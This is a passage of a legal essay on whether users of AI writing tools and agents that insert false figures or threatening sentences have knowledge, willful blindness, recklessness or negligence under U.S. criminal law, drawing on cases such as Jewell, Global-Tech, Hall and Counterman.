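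In *Regina v Dooley* (2005), an English defendant with a similar habit was cleared of possessing images "with a view to" their distribution. He normally removed files from his shared folder, but six illegal images were still there when the police arrested him. The court held that distribution had to be one of his reasons for leaving them in the folder, and the prosecution had not shown that. Dooley's offense required something closer to purpose, whereas knowing that the software shared files was enough against Martinez.

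In the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Gordon Grabau* (2024), the defendant had made no such admission. Grabau had used the file-sharing program BitTorrent for years, had a degree in computer science and worked as a technician for a company that provides IT support to other businesses. The court called it a "close call" but upheld the finding that he knew he was sharing. It left undecided whether a judge may still infer knowledge from use of the program alone, as *Dodd* had allowed.

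In these sentencing cases, the government had to prove knowledge only by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), whereas a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Eleventh Circuit explained in *United States v. Russell Hudson Cullen* that a program called Ares creates a shared folder and by default puts every later download in it, where other people can immediately download it. In 2018 the same court had reversed a Georgia man's conviction for distribution because the government offered no evidence that he knew this.

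Finding a file on a computer also does not show which user put it there. The Fifth Circuit reversed a conviction over 112 images on two computers because a reasonable jury could not have found that the defendant, rather than someone else, had knowingly possessed them. If office workers shared a machine or an account, there would be the same doubt about who clicked a rewriting button.

### Software that does not do the same thing every time

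The browser saved every page, and LimeWire shared whatever was in the folder, so someone who understood such a feature knew what it would do with a particular file. That is why Tucker's admission was enough to defeat him, and why Grabau's degree was such good evidence. AI writing tools are less predictable because they usually choose words partly at random, so the same button can leave a number unchanged one time and invent one the next.

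With such a tool, a user's technical skill is weaker evidence of what she knew. Dana understood hers and still missed the 14. Suppose the charity worker's tool adds a false figure to one document in fifty, and she runs 200 documents through it in a year. If the errors are independent, there is about a 98 percent chance that at least one document contains a false figure, so she can be practically certain that she has sent something false. But a prosecutor has to charge her over a particular report, and the chance that any one report was affected was 2 percent, which is a risk but doesn't mean she knew that report was false.

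The *Dodd* inference also depends on the purpose of the program, and people don't install word processors to make up statistics. The inference would fit a feature meant to send messages, since a user who switched it on should expect it to send them. It would be weaker for the content of those messages, and weaker still for an agent that chooses its own steps.

Of the three groups, the cruise control cases look most like an AI error, because the device did something its user had not set it to do. But their rulings are the hardest to apply to AI, because speeding was a strict liability offense and neither court had to decide whether the driver should have expected the fault.

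An English case about pop-up windows may be a better guide. In *R v Harrison*, a man had visited legal pornographic sites and had illegal images on his computer that pop-ups may have put there. According to a London solicitors' association's summary, LCCSA's *[2007] EWCA Crim 2976* (2007), the jury had to consider whether he knew that automatic pop-ups were likely, and whether they would contain illegal images. The court was satisfied that the jury had understood those questions. For the charity worker, the equivalent question is whether she knew that the button was likely to add claims of its own, and that those claims were likely to be false.

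She would be worse off than Kuchinski in one respect, because the 14 percent was on the page in front of her, while the Ninth Circuit described the cache as a protected area that the operating system warns users not to open. But the detective's argument in *Durham*, that months of use teach a person what a program does, could help her if the tool had made no mistakes in that time, as it could help Dana.

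## Knowledge and willful blindness

The jury in *Harrison* had to consider what the defendant knew was likely, which is less than knowing that a particular image was on his computer. American courts also sometimes treat a strong suspicion as knowledge, and users of embedded AI often have suspicions they never check.

Knowledge in the plain sense means being aware of a fact or practically certain of a result, and it does not depend on what a person wants. A user who tells an agent to empty a shared folder knows that her colleagues will lose their files, even if she only wants to free up disk space.

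### Proving what a user knew

Prosecutors can prove knowledge by direct evidence, such as an admission, or by circumstantial evidence, according to Just Security. For a user of embedded AI, circumstantial evidence includes her prompts and the program's logs, settings and displayed notices, some of which prove much more than others.

A prompt can come close to an admission. If the charity worker had typed "add some figures to make attendance look better", a jury could hardly believe that the 14 percent surprised her. A log is useful if it records what she did with the number, such as accepting that sentence as a separate edit or deleting a colleague's comment asking where the figure came from. A setting that lets the tool add facts proves little unless she chose it herself, since an administrator may have turned it on. A standing notice that AI makes mistakes is even weaker evidence of knowledge.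 Every user sees it above every document, so it can help to show that she knew of a risk, but not that she knew this number was false.

Jurors can combine such facts as they would in ordinary life. Judge Graber, dissenting in a drug case, imagined a husband who comes home at one in the morning every Friday, never says where he has been and has lipstick on his shirts. His wife's friends would agree that she "knows" about the affair, even if she refuses to ask.

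The inference that a person knew a fact is weaker when the fact was hidden. In a marijuana case, the Fifth Circuit noted that a jury may ordinarily infer knowledge of drugs from a person's control of the vehicle. If the drugs were in a hidden compartment, the prosecution needs further evidence that is suspicious or shows guilty knowledge. Similarly, if an AI feature put a figure in a hidden column of a workbook, the fact that the user sent the workbook would be weak evidence that she knew about the figure. Sending a report would be stronger evidence that she knew about a figure in its first paragraph.

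### The courier who stopped looking

The leading American case on suspicion is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). In a Tijuana bar, a stranger offered Charles Jewell and a friend $100 to drive a car into the United States. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He noticed an empty space in the trunk but did not investigate further. Customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment there.

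Prosecutors charged him with knowingly importing and possessing the drug, and he testified that he did not know it was in the car. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict him even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. They convicted him, and the appeals court affirmed. Judge Browning reasoned that, in common understanding, people "know" facts without being absolutely certain of them, and that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as positive knowledge. He also worried that drug traffickers would exploit any other rule, since many couriers could truthfully testify that they had no positive knowledge of what they carried.

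Anthony Kennedy, then a judge of the same court, dissented with three colleagues. He wanted jurors to hear the definition in section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, and he found that the instruction fell short of it in three ways. It did not require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs. It did not tell jurors to acquit him if he actually believed that it contained none. And it let them convict a man who was truly ignorant. To illustrate the first fault, Kennedy imagined a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. Even if the child decides to take it home without learning what is inside, he is innocent unless he knows facts that make drugs highly probable.

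### Two tests compared

Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes it does not. The text does not require her to have avoided learning the truth, but Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994), read it as covering only people who keep themselves ignorant. They point out that the Code's commentary describes the subsection as a response to willful blindness. They also argue that, on a broader reading, the drafters would have defined knowledge of a fact twice.

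The other test comes from a patent dispute over deep fryers, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc., et al. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own product infringed any patents, and did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He missed SEB's patent. Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent. Justice Alito, writing for eight justices, borrowed the doctrine of willful blindness from criminal law and set two requirements:

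1. The defendant must actually have thought it highly probable that the fact existed.
2. She must have taken deliberate action to keep from finding out.

The evidence against Pentalpha met both requirements for willful blindness. Justice Alito could see no reason for Pentalpha to withhold information from its lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

Both tests concern what the defendant herself believed, so it is not enough that a reasonable person would have been suspicious. They give different answers when the defendant has no way of checking. Suppose the charity worker notices the 14 percent and thinks it is probably wrong, but the attendance records have burned. If she sends the report anyway, she knows under the Code that the figure is false, unless she actually believes it is true. Under *Global-Tech* she is not willfully blind, because she did nothing to avoid learning the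 truth.

The Code expressly protects a person who believes that the fact does not exist, but the *Global-Tech* formula does not. Kennedy, by then a justice and the only dissenter, objected that someone can think infringement highly probable and still conclude that there is none. Trial judges can combine the tests, as in *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, the Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction. It requires awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the truth, and jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed otherwise or was simply "negligent, careless, or foolish".

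It is less clear whether merely not looking counts as a deliberate action. Alito criticized the lower court for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge. Yet he thought the two requirements were met by an Eighth Circuit version of the doctrine, under which it is enough that a person on notice of probable crime "intentionally failed to investigate". In an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit (2016) held that a jury could treat a man's failure to ask questions as deliberate ignorance. Strangers had offered him $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat, he had ridden in a van for hours to a deserted beach at midnight, and a witness said that people in the van were talking about marijuana. Those circumstances were far more extreme than those of an office worker who doesn't open a second spreadsheet.

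Neither test puts a number on "high probability". Husak and Callender imagine two tourists who each accept $100 to carry a suitcase home for a stranger. The stranger assures them that one of the suitcases is empty but won't say which. The other turns out to contain drugs, and the tourist carrying it had thought the chance of that was about even. Husak and Callender argue that anyone who would convict him if there had been only one suitcase would convict him here too, so willful ignorance, their term for willful blindness, cannot require a high probability. That may be right ethically, but courts have kept the requirement. A user who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a figure is false, and refuses to check, meets neither test, although she may be reckless.

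### Whether the reason for not looking matters

The Ninth Circuit returned to willful blindness thirty-one years after *Jewell*, in *United States of America v. Carmen Denise Heredia* (2007). Heredia was driving her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson with her children, her mother and another aunt when Border Patrol agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, packed in dryer sheets. She had noticed a smell of detergent before leaving and did not believe her aunt's story about spilled fabric softener. Her mother was nervous and carrying a lot of cash. Heredia admitted that she had suspected drugs, but said she did so only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over.

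Her lawyers argued that the doctrine should apply only to people who stay ignorant in order to have a defense if they are caught. Several Ninth Circuit decisions and three other federal appeals courts had required that motive, an idea that first appeared in a dissent by Kennedy. Judge Kozinski, writing for the majority, rejected the requirement. He thought the word "deliberately" protected defendants well enough, since someone who fails to investigate because of coercion, an emergency or a lack of meaningful choice has not deliberately avoided the truth.

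Simons (2022) writes that *Heredia* does not require proof of deliberate avoidance. That is hard to reconcile with Kozinski's statement that a jury instruction must contain both suspicion and deliberate avoidance, though his standard for avoidance is easier to meet than one that also requires motive.

Judge Kleinfeld voted to uphold the conviction but thought the majority's rule went much too far. He wrote that FedEx must realize it sometimes carries drugs, yet it does not open every parcel, because it wants to save time and money and avoid offending customers. None of those reasons is an emergency. He also thought that a man who puts his aging hippie mother's suitcase in the trunk at Thanksgiving should not have to search her clothes. In 2014 federal prosecutors charged FedEx with drug offenses over shipments for online pharmacies that, they said, officials had repeatedly warned it about.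 They dropped the case four days into the trial, according to Just Security.

An office that runs thousands of documents through an AI editor is in much the same position as FedEx, since it also skips checking to save time. Its better defense is usually the high-probability half of the test, because errors in some of its documents do not make an error in any particular one probable. That defense can weaken as documents get larger. If a clerk knows that her tool gets one record in fifty wrong and uploads 200 records in one file, the file almost certainly contains a false entry. Under the Code, a prosecutor could argue that she knew the file contained a false statement. The argument would depend on whether the statute treats each entry or the whole file as the statement. It would be harder to make under *Global-Tech*, which also requires that she acted to avoid finding the error.

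According to Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the Second, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits broadly agree with *Heredia* that willful blindness does not require a motive to avoid liability, while the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh have required one. A user who skips checking a suspicious figure because she wants to go home could therefore be willfully blind in California (Ninth Circuit) but not in Florida (Eleventh Circuit).

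### Four users

Suppose a statute applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false statement. Four people at different charities each send a county a report with a false figure that software added, and none of them noticed the figure.

Nora never wondered whether her word processor changed anything. She was not aware of any probability that the report was false, so she did not have knowledge under the Code and was not willfully blind under *Global-Tech*. Some philosophers use the term more broadly. Sarch discusses a dinner host who dislikes a guest with a seafood allergy and conveniently does not think to check the salad dressing. He accepts that people might call this willful ignorance in a moral sense, but he classes it as a form of negligence because the host was not aware of the risk.

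Frank closed an update notice without reading its warning that the new editor could insert figures. He did this deliberately, and it kept him from learning of the risk, but he had no belief about what the notice said, and people close such notices every day. He is like the child in Kennedy's example who carries a gift-wrapped package without finding out what is inside. The case against him would be stronger if he had first glimpsed a heading about invented figures. Even then, the prosecution would have to show that he thought it highly probable that this report contained a false figure. Awareness of a lesser risk is relevant to recklessness instead.

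A colleague told Alice that her plug-in wrote text with AI. Alice replied that she did not want to know, and refused to look at the plug-in's settings. She thought it highly probable that the plug-in contained AI, and she deliberately avoided finding out. That would satisfy both tests for willful blindness if the crime were knowingly submitting AI-written text. But the crime here requires knowing that the statement was false, and she had no particular suspicion that it was.

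For willful blindness, the fact that the defendant avoided learning has to be one that the crime requires him to know. In an unpublished drug case, the Ninth Circuit (2018) described the necessary awareness as awareness that "a particular fact exists", and the defendant had admitted that "of course" he suspected he was transporting drugs. Suspecting that a product contains AI is more like suspecting that a car has a secret compartment. Jewell's knowledge of the compartment counted against him because a stranger had just offered him marijuana and then money to drive the car. A text-writing plug-in usually has an innocent purpose, and much of what it writes is true.

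Alice's position changes if the colleague also told her that the plug-in had put false attendance figures in the last four reports. Suppose she now thinks this one probably contains another false figure, and when he offers to compare the report with the records, she tells him not to. She meets both tests because she is aware of a high probability that a figure is false and has acted to avoid confirming it. If he had not offered and she had not compared the figures herself, she would still have the required knowledge under the Code, but her lawyer could argue under *Global-Tech* that she took no deliberate action.

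Victor uses an agent to prepare his charity's monthly reports, and he turned off its activity log to avoid seeing what it did. This is the clearest case of deliberate avoidance, but a jury would still have to decide what he thought the log would show. If he believed that the agent was probably making up attendance for months with no records, he is willfully blind under *Global-Tech*, and under the Code he knows the reports are false. If he only felt uneasy about letting software do his job, he did not believe that any particular fact was highly probable.

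Switching off the log can itself be evidence of what Victor believed, because people do not often avoid information they expect to be favorable. Kennedy made a related argument in his *Global-Tech* dissent, that a person's attempts to eliminate evidence of knowledge may justify a jury in inferring actual knowledge, without any special doctrine. The inference would be much weaker if Victor had turned off every log on the computer to save space, or if the log displayed clients' private details to the whole office. Under the Code, switching off the log is only evidence, so Victor would be just as guilty if he had left it on and never opened it, provided that he was aware of the high probability.

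### The claim of equal culpability

Judge Browning's claim in *Jewell*, that the willfully blind are as culpable as people who know, has become the traditional justification for the doctrine. It needs three premises:

1. Some people who are willfully blind to a fact do not know it.
2. A person who does a prohibited act while willfully blind is as culpable as one who does it knowingly, if the two are otherwise alike.
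3. A court may convict a person of a crime that requires knowledge if she is as culpable as someone who has the knowledge.

If willfully blind people had knowledge, they would have the mental state the statute requires, and no justification would be necessary. Husak and Callender use an example to defend the first premise, that such people lack knowledge. Smith has a gem that he correctly believes is a diamond, but he lacks enough evidence to know it and has no means of testing it. Jones has an identical gem and identical evidence. He also has a ruby, and he knows that only a diamond would scratch it, but he does not test the gem because he does not want to learn the answer. If Smith does not know that he has a diamond, neither does Jones, since refusing a test does not add to a person's evidence. Husak and Callender add that some willfully ignorant people merely suspect the truth, and knowledge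 requires at least belief.

One reply is that such people are less common than defendants suggest. Judge Graber argued that a sensible jury will often find that a courier knew what he was carrying, without an instruction about deliberate ignorance. Husak and Callender partly agree, because the facts that discourage a person from opening a suitcase are often good evidence of what is in it, so many of the willfully ignorant do know. Another reply is to define knowledge more broadly, as the Code does. Sarch answers that the Code's definition does not match the problem, because it leaves out someone who puts the chance at 30 or 40 percent and deliberately avoids the truth, and includes someone who puts it at perhaps 60 percent, cannot feasibly investigate and makes no effort to stay ignorant.

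The second premise is the equal culpability thesis. It has to compare two people who are identical except that one knows and the other has kept herself from knowing. Showing that a willfully ignorant defendant is as culpable as some knowing offender would not be enough, because some knowing offenders are hardly culpable. Sarch imagines a secretary whose domineering boss bullies her into helping with a fraud. A slightly lazy accountant might be as culpable as she is, but nobody would convict him of fraud for his laziness.

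Yaffe, in *The Point of Mens Rea*, offers a reason to think that a person who acts with knowledge and a person who chooses not to inquire are equally culpable. On his view, knowledge matters because acting with it shows that a person gives too little weight to other people's interests. He argues from a simple formal model that the person who chooses not to inquire shows exactly as much disregard.

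An invented example, not Yaffe's own, shows how such an argument can work. Suppose that filing a report is worth 10 to Alice and that a false report does 100 of harm to others. If she files one knowing it is false, she must count other people's losses at no more than a tenth of her own, or the harm would outweigh her gain. Now suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the report is false, and she can check without any effort. If she counted other people's losses at a fifth of her own, she would weigh the harm from a false report at 20 against a gain of 10, so she would check and file only if the report was true. Filing without checking therefore shows that she counts their losses at a tenth or less, just like the person who knows. If she had no way to check, filing would show only that she counted them at a third or less, because the expected harm would be 30, and a third of that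 is 10.

This result depends on the check being free. If checking costs her 3, she might count other people's losses at up to a fifth of their full value and still not check. The result also assumes she cares only about her gain and the harm. Some people have another reason for not wanting to know, so their refusal to check shows less about how they regard others.

Hellman, in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), uses such people to object to the second premise. Her examples include a criminal defense lawyer who suspects that his client will commit perjury and a doctor who suspects that a patient is lying about her pain. Hellman concludes that people who contrive their own ignorance are only sometimes as culpable as those who know, so willful blindness is not an appropriate substitute for knowledge. Kennedy also raised the lawyer's case in his *Global-Tech* dissent and, citing Hellman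 and the legal scholar David Luban, suggested that culpability may depend on a person's reasons for remaining blind. Husak and Callender define a person as willfully ignorant only if she wants to be able to escape blame or liability if caught, so laziness or a lack of curiosity is not enough.

Motive seems to explain the difference between Victor and a worker who turns off the same log to protect clients' privacy. But Sarch rejects a motive requirement, partly because criminal law does not usually consider motive in deciding guilt. His version of the thesis, in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), relies on a duty to investigate reasonably. As Webster summarizes it in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one, other things being equal, if she is culpable enough for breaching a duty to inform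 herself reasonably. The worker who protected her clients may have breached that duty only slightly, or not at all if she checked the reports some other way.

Sarch's version excuses the people who most deserve it, but a jury would have to decide how much investigation was reasonable. Kleinfeld complained in *Heredia* that a criminal duty to investigate had no basis in the drug statute. With office software, it would also be unclear what the duty required, since nobody has settled how carefully a person should read a page that a program has rewritten.

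The third premise may be the weakest. Husak and Callender think courts should not ask whether the willfully ignorant are equally culpable, because a defendant who lacks the mental state in the statute has not committed the crime. Their article defends the principle of legality, that there should be no punishment without a law. Its first example of a violation is a Nazi provision that let judges use an analogy with an existing offense to punish an act that deserved punishment. Kennedy wrote in *Global-Tech* that "judges should not broaden a legislative proscription by analogy".

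Graber also argued from the text of the drug laws that Congress could have included willful ignorance if it had wanted to, since it had written phrases such as "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" elsewhere, even in the same section. Kozinski replied that "reasonable cause to believe" is a lower standard, which depends on what a reasonable person would think, and that its use elsewhere is no evidence of what "knowingly" means.

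Sarch admits that treating willfully ignorant defendants as if they knew is a legal fiction. He would allow it only where the defendant's culpability matches, in type and degree, the culpability the legislature was guarding against when it defined the crime. A defendant's culpability for cheating on his taxes, however great, cannot substitute for knowledge of the drugs in his car. Where courts lack the authority to make the substitution, Sarch would have legislatures enact it.

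A legislature that adopts section 2.02(7) has largely answered the objection about legality, because the statute then contains the broader meaning of knowledge. But the section also covers the charity worker whose records burned, and the equal culpability thesis does not justify convicting her of the knowing offense, since she did nothing to stay ignorant. If she thought there was a 60 percent chance that the figure was false, then with the numbers used for Alice, she could be giving other people's losses up to a sixth of the weight she gives her own, compared with a tenth for someone who knew.

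## Recklessness and negligence about what AI might do

A user who sends AI-edited text without rereading it is likely to think the text is probably fine but might not be. That falls short of knowledge even under the Code's broad definition, but it may be recklessness, which is enough for any offense under the Code's default rule. The federal hacking statute also punishes some reckless damage to computers, and judges have found lawyers reckless for filing citations that AI invented.

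### The two tests

Under section 2.02(2) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if she should have noticed such a risk but did not. In both cases, she must also have deviated grossly from ordinary standards, given the nature and purpose of what she was doing and the circumstances she knew about.

A skiing case shows how courts apply these words. In April 1997, witnesses saw Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, going straight down a bumpy slope at Vail, leaning back with his arms out, too fast to stop. He flew off a knoll and hit Allen Cobb, who died of a fractured skull. Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter, but two lower courts rejected the charge before trial. The second reasoned that a risk of death is substantial only if death is more likely than not.

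In the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000), Justice Bender held that a risk can be substantial at well below fifty percent, because its size depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who points a revolver with one bullet at another person's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk of killing him, though the chance is at most one in six. A fairly high chance of a very minor harm is probably not substantial. Whether the risk is unjustifiable depends on what the person was trying to achieve. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 75 percent chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it.

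The jury convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide instead of manslaughter, and the Colorado Court of Appeals affirmed in *People v. Hall* (2002). The jurors apparently doubted that even a trained racer had been aware of the risk. Recklessness will often be harder to prove against software users than it was against Hall, who at least knew how fast he was going.

The Colorado court also warned judges against describing conduct too generally. Installing a heater is normally safe, but wiring a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit is not. Editing a document with AI is also ordinary, so a jury would have to consider more specific conduct, such as sending patients their dosage instructions without reading them after an AI tool had rewritten them.

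In *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, Robinson objects that codes based on the Model Penal Code define when a person deserves punishment for disregarding a risk but never state which risks the law prohibits. His objection applies well to office software, because no rule sets how often a tool may make errors before somebody has to check its work. The first clear answer may come from a verdict.

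### One document or four hundred

Suppose Priya sends reports to county agencies for work. She runs each one through a tool that she knows inserts a false statement in one document in 200. Over a year she sends 400 reports without reading them.

If the errors are independent, the chance that all 400 reports are clean is 0.995 to the 400th power, or about 13 percent. She therefore has about an 87 percent chance of sending at least one false report, and on average she will send two. As with the charity worker's 200 documents, though, the risk she took with any one report was far smaller, here half of one percent.

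The text of the Code supports the smaller number, because the risk has to be that "the material element exists", and the element is the falsity of the statement she is charged with making. According to Porat, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, courts in other fields also generally refuse to combine the probabilities of separate claims, with many exceptions. The larger number would also make Priya far more reckless than a colleague with the same habit who sends only four reports a year and so has about a 2 percent chance of sending a false one. Yet an agency that receives a report from either of them faces the same danger.

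A prosecutor could reply that the Code defines "conduct" to include, where relevant, a series of acts. If Priya decided in January to read nothing all year, that one decision carried the 87 percent risk. *Hall* gives this argument some support because the court held that a defendant need not endanger any specific person. The court cited a case in which a driver disregarded the risk that "any of the cars on the road" might contain children. But a driver endangers everyone on the road at once, whereas Priya pressed "send" 400 times and could have started reading at any point. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger if she had uploaded all 400 reports in one batch.

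The choice of number affects whether the risk looks substantial, but it hardly affects whether the risk was justified, because the time needed for checking also grows with the number of documents. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes per report and always finds the error. Priya would spend nearly 17 hours checking, on average, to catch one false statement, whether she sends 400 reports or 4,000. If the tool marks its changes and she can review them in ten seconds per report, she would spend about 33 minutes.

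Much then depends on how bad the error would be. If the false statement is usually something like a wrong room number, few law-abiding people would spend 17 hours to prevent it, and Priya's habit would not be a gross deviation from ordinary standards. If it is an attendance figure that a grant depends on, 17 hours may still seem excessive, but refusing to spend 33 minutes would be hard to defend. If the documents tell patients how much medicine to take, it seems reasonable to spend even 17 hours preventing one wrong dose, and a one-in-200 risk could be substantial for each letter on its own.

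Priya's purpose also matters. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's reporter, who wrote that taking even a substantial risk may not be reckless "when the actor seeks to serve a proper purpose". An emergency officer who sends out flood warnings without reading them, because people could die during a delay, has such a purpose. Priya would have a weaker justification if she only wanted to leave early on Fridays.

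It is less clear whether a user is reckless when the risk is tiny but there is no good reason to take it. Simons (2003), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, asks whether "substantial" and "unjustifiable" are independent requirements or depend on each other. If they are independent, taking a half-percent chance of a minor misstatement is not reckless, even when checking takes ten seconds, because the risk is not substantial. If they depend on each other, even a risk that small could be reckless when the user has no reason to take it. The Colorado court analyzed the two requirements separately, which would help Priya with minor errors.

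The per-document reading is better for deciding whether Priya committed the offense, since that is what the prosecutor has to prove. Her habit is still relevant as evidence, because someone who skipped one report on a busy afternoon may have forgotten the risk, but someone who skipped 400 while knowing the error rate can't easily claim she never thought of it.

### What the user has to be aware of

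Users seldom know an AI tool's error rate, but most have a vague idea that AI makes mistakes. How much that idea helps a prosecutor prove recklessness depends on two questions that Simons's essay raises. What exactly must a reckless person be aware of? And should awareness include "latent" knowledge, which she could recall if she considered the matter for even a moment?

Suppose Dana, the billing clerk, has read that chatbots invent facts but never connected this with the polish button in her billing program. If someone had asked her whether the button could add a number, she might have said, "I suppose so." This latent knowledge seems too little to make her reckless, because almost any adult could answer such a question correctly about almost any danger. Every driver knows that a car may be in the blind spot, and if that knowledge made a driver who forgot to look reckless, there would be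 little left for negligence to cover. The Code's phrase "consciously disregards" also suggests that the risk must be in the person's mind at the time. Under this reading, a clerk who never thinks about her tools is better off than one who worries about them and clicks anyway, but a legislature that finds this unacceptable can punish negligence.

It also matters which mistakes a user expects from AI. She might expect misspelled names, clumsy sentences or invented statistics. For the false statement offense, the relevant risk is that the tool put a false statement in the document, and a user who expects only clumsy sentences is not aware of that risk. She also can't learn much about one company's editor from a story about another company's chatbot, since the editor may make that kind of error often or hardly ever.

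A user can also be aware of the right kind of risk but badly underestimate it. If Priya had believed the tool invented something once in 100,000 documents, she would have been aware of a risk, but not a substantial one. The Code does not directly settle whether she must realize how large the risk is. Since the Code's test for her deviation depends on the circumstances she knew about, her low estimate should count in her favor if she honestly held it.

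Prosecutors will usually have to prove awareness indirectly. Under *Hall*, jurors may infer it from a defendant's training and experience, as a Wyoming court did with a former army rifleman whose father had also taught him never to point a gun at anyone. They may consider what a reasonable person with the defendant's knowledge would have understood, but they may not convict someone who was actually unaware of the risk, however obvious it was. If an employee who ran her office's workshop on AI errors said that the possibility of one had not occurred to her, jurors would probably not believe her, though they could well believe a new hire who had attended no workshop.

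Many AI products display a general warning that the software can make mistakes. Such a warning proves that a user was aware of a risk only if she read it, and even then it does not give the error rate, which could be one document in five or one in 5,000. If few people read the warning, a jury has no good reason to infer that she did. An email from the help desk saying that the tool had added false figures to last month's reports would be much stronger evidence, especially if she had replied to it. A box that she had to tick before each use, stating that she had checked the numbers, would be stronger evidence than the warning but weaker than the email, because people tick boxes without reading them.

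Under a negligence statute, it is enough that the defendant should have been aware of the risk, so an unread warning counts for something because it gave her an easy way to find out. But her failure must be a gross deviation from a reasonable person's care, so evidence that hardly anyone reads these warnings would help the defense. The prosecution could answer that a whole office can be grossly careless, which a jury is more likely to accept when the work involves patients' doses than when it involves a newsletter.

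German law, unlike the MPC, has no separate category of recklessness, as Gaakeer explains in *The Knowledge of Causes and the Secret Motions of Things*. A person who foresees a possible result and reconciles herself to it acts intentionally, under a doctrine called *dolus eventualis*. If she earnestly relies on the result not happening, she is at most negligent. German courts imposed a life sentence for murder after an illegal street race killed another driver. In an earlier case, the Dutch Supreme Court found that a man who had driven at double the speed limit and killed five people was extremely negligent but had not acted intentionally, because he had not accepted that he might die himself. Under the MPC, Priya's attitude would make little difference if she consciously took an unjustifiable risk, but in Germany, thinking "It'll be fine" rather than "So what if it's wrong?" could change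 the kind of liability she faces.

### When the software drafts a threat

Legislatures can choose the mental state required for most offenses, but the Constitution sets a minimum for threats. From 2014 to 2016 Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a Colorado musician he had never met, opening new accounts whenever she blocked him. In some he wrote about violence happening to her. She stopped walking alone and canceled performances. At his trial for stalking, the prosecution did not have to show that he understood how his messages would sound. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

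In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to set aside the judgment. According to TeachPrivacy, a privacy education site, the Court held that a state must show that the defendant consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his communications as threatening violence. Justice Kagan reasoned that people who fear punishment for an innocent remark may censor themselves. She chose recklessness as a compromise, accepting that the rule would protect some real threats because prosecutors cannot always prove what a speaker was thinking. *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law* (Rosen, 2024), a summary for Colorado legislators, describes a speaker who is aware that others could see a threat of violence and sends the message anyway.

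Suppose Marcus, a landscaper, drafts a polite reminder to a customer who owes him $600, clicks a button marked "more assertive" and sends the result unread. The tool has added a sentence saying that bad things happen to customers who don't pay, and the frightened customer calls the police. A reasonable reader might well see a threat, and a reasonable sender would probably have read the message first. After *Counterman*, those two facts are not enough to convict Marcus of making a threat. The prosecution must also prove that he was aware of a substantial risk that the message would come across as a threat of violence.

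The Court was thinking of speakers who know their own words but may misjudge the effect, whereas Marcus did not know what the words were. Its formula can still be applied to him, but he would have to be aware that the tool might write something threatening. Knowing that it sometimes invents figures would not be enough, because a false number does not frighten anyone. It would be different if the same button had produced a menacing line the week before and he had deleted it, or if he had typed "scare him a bit" into the prompt. If he read the new sentence and took it for ordinary tough talk, he would be in much the same position as the speakers the Court had in mind.

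Justice Barrett, dissenting, would have required only that a reasonable listener who knew the context would see a threat. Under that standard, Marcus could be convicted without proof of what he knew. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Counterman's conviction could not stand, but thought recklessness was too low a standard for threats in general. She also pointed out that online messages lack cues such as tone of voice. That problem is worse when the sender has not read his own message.

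*Counterman* sets a minimum, so a legislature can still require knowledge or purpose for threats, but it cannot make carelessness with an AI tool enough to convict. Sotomayor noted that Counterman had been prosecuted for stalking, which involves repeated contact, and courts may disagree about how far the rule applies in such cases. The rule applies more clearly to a single message like Marcus's.

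### A fuel tank, two dogs and cars that steer themselves

No court has yet had to apply these tests to many ordinary users of office AI, but prosecutors have brought recklessness and negligence charges over other products that people did not fully control. The outcomes depended heavily on how specific the warnings were and whose job it was to watch the product.

In *State v. Ford Motor Co.*, Indiana prosecutors charged the company with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto's fuel tank killed three people. They argued that Ford's executives knew the design was dangerous and left it alone to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. Just Security takes the acquittal as a sign that the bar for such charges is high, which is plausible, although jurors do not give reasons for their verdicts. Ford designed the car, so the case is more relevant to the makers of AI tools than to people who use them.

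*People v. Knoller* concerned an animal, but the defendant's position was closer to a user's. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large Presa Canario dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People told her that the dogs had killed livestock, and advised her to muzzle and train them. The dogs threatened people or other dogs, or got out of control, about 30 times, and she admitted she was not strong enough to hold them. She kept walking them without muzzles, and they killed a neighbor in the hallway.

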